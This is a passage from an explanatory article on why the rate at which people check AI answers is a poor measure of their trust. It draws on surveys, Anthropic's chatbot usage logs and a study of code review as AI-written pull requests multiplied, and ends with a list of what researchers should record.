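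Single questions are also imprecise measures. If each had a reliability of 0.6, where 1 means no random error, a true correlation of −0.25 would appear as −0.15. Pyae acknowledges that random error makes correlations look weaker, and claims only to have ruled out a moderate or strong one.

Uneven checking costs could hide a link even if both measures were perfect. In this invented example, half of 200 users have quick checks and half have slow ones:

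| | Trusting users who check | Doubtful users who check |
|---|---|---|
| Quick checks | 45 of 75 (60%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Slow checks | 5 of 25 (20%) | 30 of 75 (40%) |
| All users | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

Trusting users have a checking rate 20 percentage points lower than doubtful users, whether checks are quick or slow. Across all users, the difference disappears because most trusting users have quick checks and most doubtful users have slow ones. This pattern is plausible because quick checks can raise trust.

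However, the example doesn't show that this happened in Pyae's survey. Pyae argues that chatbot users can check facts quickly, but the survey didn't measure how long checks took or how much this varied. If checks took longer for the more trusting participants, the link would have looked stronger than it was. The survey is also compatible with Pyae's explanation that people check answers out of habit.

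### When a check costs data and access

*Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025), which reports a survey of AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, uses the term for the extra work people do when an AI system doesn't fit their circumstances. It cites earlier research on what makes answers harder to verify in such settings, including unreliable connections, expensive mobile data, paywalls and a shortage of local reference sources. A student who pays for data by the megabyte may trust an answer no more than a student with free broadband does, but she pays more to open and compare three websites.

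Oyemike and colleagues' evidence that connection problems reduce checking is suggestive at best. Among the 385 people whose problems they could classify, 80.7 per cent of those who complained of a weak signal or slow loading checked answers, compared with 87.2 per cent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about 14 points lower to 1 point higher. They nevertheless write that users with connection problems verify less, because checking needs the same scarce bandwidth.

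People without connection problems may also have checked more because more of them doubted the answers, and not only because checking was easier for them. Everyone in this group of 385 reported at least one kind of problem with AI, so those without connection problems must have reported another. One such problem was that the AI gave wrong answers, spread misinformation or didn't show its sources, and people who reported it were more likely to check (91.5 against 80.8 per cent).

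Of the 411 respondents, 84.6 per cent said they cross-checked AI answers with an outside source. The gap between this and F-Secure's 29.9 per cent does not show that Kenyans and Nigerians trust AI less than Americans and Britons, because the first survey counted respondents as checkers if they named any source, while F-Secure's figure includes only people who check regularly. Oyemike and colleagues also recruited online, and 95 per cent of their respondents were under 35, so they probably missed many of the people for whom checking is most expensive. They avoid treating verification as a measure of trust, and recommend that designers track the time and data it takes.

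### Polished output in usage logs

Usage logs don't depend on people remembering how often they check, but they cover only what happens inside the tool. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in January 2026. In 1,209 of them, Claude produced an artifact, such as an app, code or a document. Users in these conversations were less likely than in the rest to identify missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7 points) or question the model's reasoning (3.1 points).

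Anthropic reports only a correlation between polished output and less checking for errors, though The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, said in a headline that polished output makes users less likely to check. Anthropic suggests that users may see no need to question work that looks finished, but also that precision may matter less in these tasks, or that users may check the work elsewhere, for example by running the code.

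Another possible explanation, which Anthropic doesn't mention, is that artifacts are harder to check, as long texts and code often are. Users might doubt an artifact as much as a short reply but question it less because they don't know where to start.

Lower engagement doesn't seem to explain the gap in questioning. When Claude produced artifacts, users stated their goals more often (by 14.7 percentage points) and were more likely to refine the work over several exchanges (by 9.7 points). Across the whole sample, conversations with such refinement were 5.6 times as likely to include questions about Claude's reasoning, so the gap would probably be wider if we compared conversations with equal amounts of refinement.

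Counting checks made outside the conversation could considerably change the findings. In F-Secure's survey, 76.8 per cent of people who check answers said they search online, while only about one in five said they ask the same chatbot again. Chat logs would include the second kind of check but not the first. To test the effect of polish, Anthropic could show the same claims to some users as a plain reply and to others as a formatted document, with the same source links in both so that checking takes about the same effort.

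### Twice as much code to review

Reviewers at work often can't choose how much they have to check. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI, measured by the number of pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests each per month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

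The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share approved without comment stayed near 50 per cent. The share reviewed by automated tools rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

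Someone who saw only the percentages might conclude that reviewers had come to trust AI-written code. The picture changes when we convert the percentages into amounts of work, starting from 100 pull requests:

| | Before | After | Growth | Growth per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1× | 2.1× |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 | 2.4× | 1.6× |
| With a human comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
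| Approved without comment | 50 | 155 | 3.1× | 2.1× |

These numbers are approximate, partly because the starting shares and starting volume may not come from exactly the same months. Still, they show that people reviewed far more code than before, but a smaller share of it. The number of commented reviews per reviewer hardly changed. He and colleagues likewise found that the median reviewer wrote about three a month throughout.

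If the company's reviewers had each written as many commented reviews as before, the growth in pull requests alone would have lowered the share with a comment from 39 to about 19 per cent. The actual share was about 21 per cent, so the fall could have happened without any change in the reviewers' trust.

The approval rate is no easier to interpret. A reviewer who has two hours for ten pull requests can spend 12 minutes on each. With twenty, she can spend 6 minutes on each, or review ten carefully and approve the rest after a glance. Rejecting the rest would hold up her colleagues, and she would need to read them to give a reason. Her approvals may depend more on how much time she had than on what she thought of the code.

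Reviewers may also have placed more trust in the AI that wrote the code, the colleague who submitted it or the automated tool that had already reviewed it, but an approval doesn't show which. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise, so reviewers may have had good reason to look less closely, though He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects. They interpret the changes in reviewing as a result of demand outgrowing capacity, and don't claim that reviewers' trust increased.

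Researchers could use the log for a better test, even though nobody varied the workload deliberately. They could compare how often the same reviewer comments on similar changes by the same authors in busy and quiet weeks. If she comments on a larger share in quiet weeks, lack of time was probably limiting her comments in busy ones. If the share stays low in quiet weeks, trust becomes a more plausible explanation, along with habit and the other causes described earlier.

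### What to record

A log can record many of the necessary details automatically. A survey can capture more of them by asking about the last AI answer a person received instead of her general habits, because she is more likely to remember what that question was about and whether she could check the answer. Surveys can also ask separately whether people believe an answer is correct and whether they feel able to verify it. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* did this with 23 participants and found that the share who believed an answer exceeded the share who felt able to verify it by up to 16.8 percentage points, or only about four people.

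Before anyone reads a checking rate as a measure of trust, the survey or log should record, for each answer or for a random sample of answers:

- the task, and what the user would lose if the answer were wrong
- how long a check would take, what it would cost in money or data, and whether the user has a source and the skill to use it
- how long the user would need to do the work without the AI
- how likely the user thought it was, before any check, that this answer was wrong
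- what counted as a check, including checks outside the tool and checks by other people or software
- how many other answers the user had to deal with, and in how much time
- whether she then used the answer, corrected it, redid the work, dropped it or put off the check until later
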